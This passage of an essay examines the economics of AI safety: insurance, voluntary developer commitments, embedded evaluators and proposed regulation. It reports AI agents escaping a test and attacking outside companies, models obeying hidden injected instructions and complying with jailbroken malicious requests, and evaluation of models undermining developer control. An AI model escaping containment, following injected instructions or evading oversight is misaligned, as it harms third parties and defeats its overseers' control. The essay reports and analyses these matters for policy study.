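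The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work, so they had reason to emphasize how common it is, but none to overstate the models' quality. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had given much the same account in October 2025, saying the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model, which he called good, fast and cheap.

At least some Chinese models had weaker safeguards. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models with a common jailbreak. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they read. The center is part of a government competing with China, and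 the models it tested are now old.

Those two weaknesses matter differently to a buyer. A food-delivery company loses nothing if its customer-service model could be tricked into explaining how to make a poison, because its customers don't ask about that. But an agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions could leak the company's own data. A careful company can guard against that leak with a sandbox and filters. It may find an open-weight model safer in one respect, since it can run the model on its own servers and keep customers' data there.

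An adopter can therefore choose a Chinese model and still exercise good oversight. But that choice doesn't reward the developer for safeguards that protect other people, and a competitor that spends heavily on such safeguards has to recover the cost from customers who could get a capable model for much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one.

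### How insurers could put a price on safety

Insurance could reward precautions that customers never notice. Suppose the retailer's refund agent has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a $2 million loss. An insurer has to charge at least $100,000 to break even. If monitoring reduces the chance to 2 percent, the break-even premium falls to $40,000. An insurer that can verify the monitoring can offer a discount of up to $60,000, and the retailer will buy the monitoring if it costs less than that. If the insurer can't verify it, the premium stays the same and the insured retailer has little reason to monitor, a problem economists call moral hazard.

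Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the ways insurers fight moral hazard: they make customers pay part of each loss, set individual premiums, carry out inspections, refuse cover to careless firms and reject claims from those that broke the terms. Some also fund safety research. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, hope for something similar in AI to what happened in commercial property, where owners installed new roofs to reduce rising premiums. Their precedent is cyber insurance. But Trout also notes cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

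AI is difficult to insure because insurers have few past losses from which to calculate a premium, and because one failure can affect many customers at once. Burglaries at two shops are mostly unrelated, but if thousands of companies use the same model, one faulty update could lead to thousands of claims on the same day.

Some insurers have excluded AI from their coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering them clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of policy. Older policies often don't mention AI, so companies discover after a loss whether they are covered.

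Specialist insurers sell the missing cover in limited amounts. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began covering losses from faulty chatbots, but only if the chatbot performed worse than it had when the insurer assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout, offers up to $50 million of cover for AI agents that pass its audit. These policies give adopters an incentive to test and monitor their AI systems, though nobody has published a controlled study of whether insured firms have fewer failures. Developers weaken that incentive when they promise to cover their customers' losses. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to maintain sales.

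Frontier developers can get far too little insurance cover for the claims they could face. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought that figure was too high. Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

A catastrophe would exceed both the developer's insurance coverage and its entire wealth. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer expects to lose only $1 billion, because no court can collect more than it owns. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Insurance against the whole harm would cost at least $10 billion a year, and nine-tenths of that would protect victims whom the developer could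 never have compensated, so it has no financial reason to buy it. An insurer that covers only the first $100 billion would reward a precaution that made the accident less likely, but not one that reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $200 billion, because it would pay $100 billion either way.

Trout argues that insurance could do the most good for this kind of accident, because customers already punish faulty products but have little reason to punish harm to outsiders. He doesn't expect the market to provide this insurance, since policies usually exclude catastrophic risks. He proposes that the law require the main developers to insure against catastrophe, ideally through a specialized mutual insurer that they own jointly. He would bar each developer from using an insurer it owns by itself, because the developer would still bear the risk. Each member of a mutual would help pay for the others'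 disasters, so it would have good reason to insist that they take precautions.

Trout's employer could gain from more AI insurance, although it did not fund the article. A harder problem is that a trillion dollars is more than the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, which the broker Aon put at roughly $700 billion in 2025. Any legally required coverage would have to stop well below the worst case, and the developer would still have no financial reason to prevent harm above that limit.

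## What AI developers do when safety is voluntary

Developers know their own costs and prospects better than outside researchers do, so their voluntary actions are useful evidence of what they think safety is worth to them. The evidence is imperfect because a developer may hold back a model on principle, or publish a safety policy to try to prevent a law. Actions that took a lot of money or time are the most informative, along with promises that developers dropped once keeping them became expensive.

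### Promises and performance

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored 83 percent and Apple 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, each scored at least 60 percent.

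These scores partly measure how much a company discloses. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Model weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so most of those 11 were presumably protecting them without disclosing how. The White House commitments were also often vague, and the government set up no way to monitor them, so it could be hard to tell whether a company that disclosed nothing had done anything.

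The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades developers on a wider range of practices. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or D−. None scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. As a campaign group, the institute may grade harshly, but its ranking resembles the White House scores. In both, the best-known developers scored well above the rest but far below full marks.

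Safety spending is harder to compare because developers don't publish budgets on a common basis. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling very capable AI. Less than a year later it dissolved the team responsible, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received close to that share.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently transferred dozens of technical employees from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability leads. If each of those 100 costs the company $1 million a year, together they cost $100 million, or a third of 1 percent of the $30 billion annual revenue rate it announced in April. The full cost is probably much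 higher, since it includes the value of whatever these people would otherwise have built.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Most large developers now publish frameworks that link a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks.

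In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." The company would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

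The clause has some logic, though Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. Suppose 100 criminals want a model's help and OpenAI's filter would stop 95 of them. If a rival then releases an equally capable model with no filter, most of the 95 can use that model instead. OpenAI's filter now prevents much less harm, while its wrongful refusals do as much damage as before, or more if annoyed customers can switch to the same rival.

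But every other developer can reason the same way. If each needs to be only a little more careful than the least careful, a single reckless release can lower the standard for the whole industry. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had already included a similar exception, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The requirement to announce any adjustment at least lets outsiders see when the standard falls.

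### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, was the best-known of these frameworks. It set out safeguards for each level of capability, and Anthropic promised to pause if it reached a level without the matching safeguards. Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research.

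Anthropic gave competition as one reason for its new policy. PC Gamer quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

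Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation when it announced the change:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was enough to stop Anthropic claiming that the risk was low but not enough to prove that it was high.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
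- The highest levels of protection might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organization RAND had described security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

The same announcement contains some of the best evidence of what safety was worth to the company. Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, in May 2025, and it writes that it did so alone and at reasonable cost. It kept those safeguards but dropped its promise to stop if it could not meet the later, much more expensive levels. The accident model predicts this behavior for a firm that bears only part of the harm.

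A more charitable reading of Anthropic's decision to withdraw its promise to stop is that the promise protected nobody because nobody could have kept it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Holden Karnofsky supported the changes and considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. Even on the charitable reading, the public had less protection than it appeared to have. A voluntary promise to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one before reaching the levels where keeping it would have been hardest.

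Anthropic's new policy lists the safeguards it will pursue whatever its rivals do and, separately, those it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires the company to publish safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. *Time* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The promise therefore applies only when a delay is least likely to make the company fall behind.

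### Testing time, delays and withheld models

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, while GPT-4's testers got six months. The Decoder linked those reports to the framework OpenAI published the same month, in which the company said it had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases.

A computer can now run in an hour tests that used to take a team a week, so a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less testing. But some questions still take a long time to answer. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out whether its models help people with biological work, and says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish. A developer that waited for the results would always be at least one model behind.

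Developers sometimes hold models back. The clearest case is Anthropic's Mythos, which Daniela Amodei said customers wanted released. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced a further delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse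 improve, and Constantin reports that this delayed some launches.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it, a much larger sacrifice than publishing a policy. But Anthropic will get some of the benefit itself, because anyone who stole the weights would have a copy of its most valuable product. Its competitors also show little sign of having paused. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models.

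Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier at $83 a share, and *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the price rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading after the news. This is weak evidence that the market rewards caution, because the shares had fallen below $83 the week before and must have recovered to around $91.50 just before the rise. That is a gain of about 10 percent in a few days with no such announcement, so the 8 percent rise could easily have had another cause. Investors may also have welcomed the prospect of rules that would slow Anthropic's rivals.

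### Outsiders inside the companies

Developers have also let outsiders examine their work when no law required it. This is good evidence that they don't act only to attract customers, since an evaluator may find something embarrassing and few buyers would notice if there were no evaluation.

Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that ran the trial of AI coding tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

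OpenAI followed a month later with four organizations:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Arrangement | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Find out whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| METR | Agreed access to records and versions of a model | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date |
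| Goodfire | Researchers working inside OpenAI | Study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of that promise. Researchers said much the same in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

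Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In return, Apollo can tell the public about these limits, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential. Apollo has already used that right, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the restrictions may leave it unable to reach a definite finding.

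Anthropic's arrangement has limits too. In November, METR published a review of the company's August report on its models' risks (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

METR's evaluators agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Within weeks, Anthropic said it met its threshold for a dramatic speed-up.

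METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information "could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding it serves safety, since faster rivals would mean a faster race, but it serves Anthropic's business equally well. Readers at least know that evidence is missing, whereas the chemical companies in Responsible Care originally needed no outside reviewer.

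### Practices that spread

OpenAI's decision to admit evaluators soon after Anthropic did fits what Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this works through recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Good researchers are scarce, so a developer can benefit from safety practices even if its customers are indifferent to them.

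Amodei is not a neutral source, and his account of recruitment is anecdotal. But Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to its scaling policy within a few months, and that some companies added comparable filters against biological weapons.

However, governments were also pushing developers to adopt safety practices. Britain asked developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework days before the next summit, in Seoul. In 2026, developers signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside evaluators. Some of the apparent race to the top may therefore be an attempt to satisfy governments before they legislate.

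Once rivals copy a practice, it no longer helps the developer that introduced it to recruit. Amodei also acknowledges that a developer has the most influence on others when it leads the field, but that staying ahead speeds the field up.

### If safety pays, why ask for rules?

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Dario Amodei (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Signing required little sacrifice, because the statement asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown.

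In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must slow the improvement of their models, partly because AI had begun to speed up AI research. He also cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Customers could not have prevented this by choosing a safer product, since the agents were still in testing.

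In November he outlined a law for developers at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarizes it, the law would require them to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and to admit outside evaluators. Government or licensed testers could block training or release. After training a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

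A company that profits from safety can still want a law that makes every developer wait. Suppose waiting 60 days saves a developer $300 million in expected losses from accidents. If it waits alone, it loses $1 billion in business to rivals, for a net loss of $700 million. If everyone waits, it loses only $100 million in business, for a net gain of $200 million. The developer would sincerely ask for a compulsory wait and rationally refuse to wait alone. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

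Anthropic's conduct partly fits this explanation. It has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require. The comparison is rough because the company calls its wait an experiment that it may extend, and the legal wait might apply to fewer models. Still, it suggests that a fairly cautious developer will do less on its own than it thinks the industry should do.

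### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's "AI czar", rejects this reasoning. He argues that developers don't need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. In December, Axios reported that he had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

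He is right that Anthropic needed no permission to delay its next model. But a joint slowdown may break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. Liability would make developers pay for more of the harm they cause, but not for harm that victims can't trace to a model or that exceeds the developer's assets.

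Regulatory capture is a reasonable suspicion, because rules can protect large companies by imposing costs that small ones can't afford. An audit that costs $50 million a year would take less than 0.2 percent of revenue from a developer earning $30 billion, but a quarter from one earning $200 million. Exempting companies far from the frontier would spare most start-ups, but a challenger would face the full cost just as it began to seriously threaten the leaders. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, which wants to slow the race, is currently winning it.

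Two features of Amodei's plan don't fit the capture theory well. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", whereas a company that wanted protection from troublesome rules would probably ask for one federal standard that overrode stricter state laws. The wait before using a much stronger model would also bind the leading company first, since it is the most likely to have one. If its competitors could carry on as usual, they would have two or three months to catch up.

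Both explanations may be partly true. A rule can solve a real collective-action problem and still favor the companies that helped write it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) accepts the need for regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two:

- **Support for costly versions of the law.** If developers want safety, they should still support a bill that outsiders have rewritten to put more of the cost on the leaders. If they want protection from competitors, their support should fade. Support for a rule that merely requires what a company already does is weak evidence either way.
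- **What rivals do once they can check on each other.** If fear of falling behind is the main obstacle, credible reports that one developer has slowed should make others more willing to follow. If they speed up instead, a voluntary approach has little chance.
- **What happens to challengers.** After a law takes effect, researchers could check whether new companies still reach the frontier and whether the leaders' prices and profits rise. There are so few frontier developers that the answer might take years.

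Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay to its next model if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January. METR's staff may then be able to judge whether the work was finished, and Anthropic's new shareholders will be able to see what its competitors released in the meantime.
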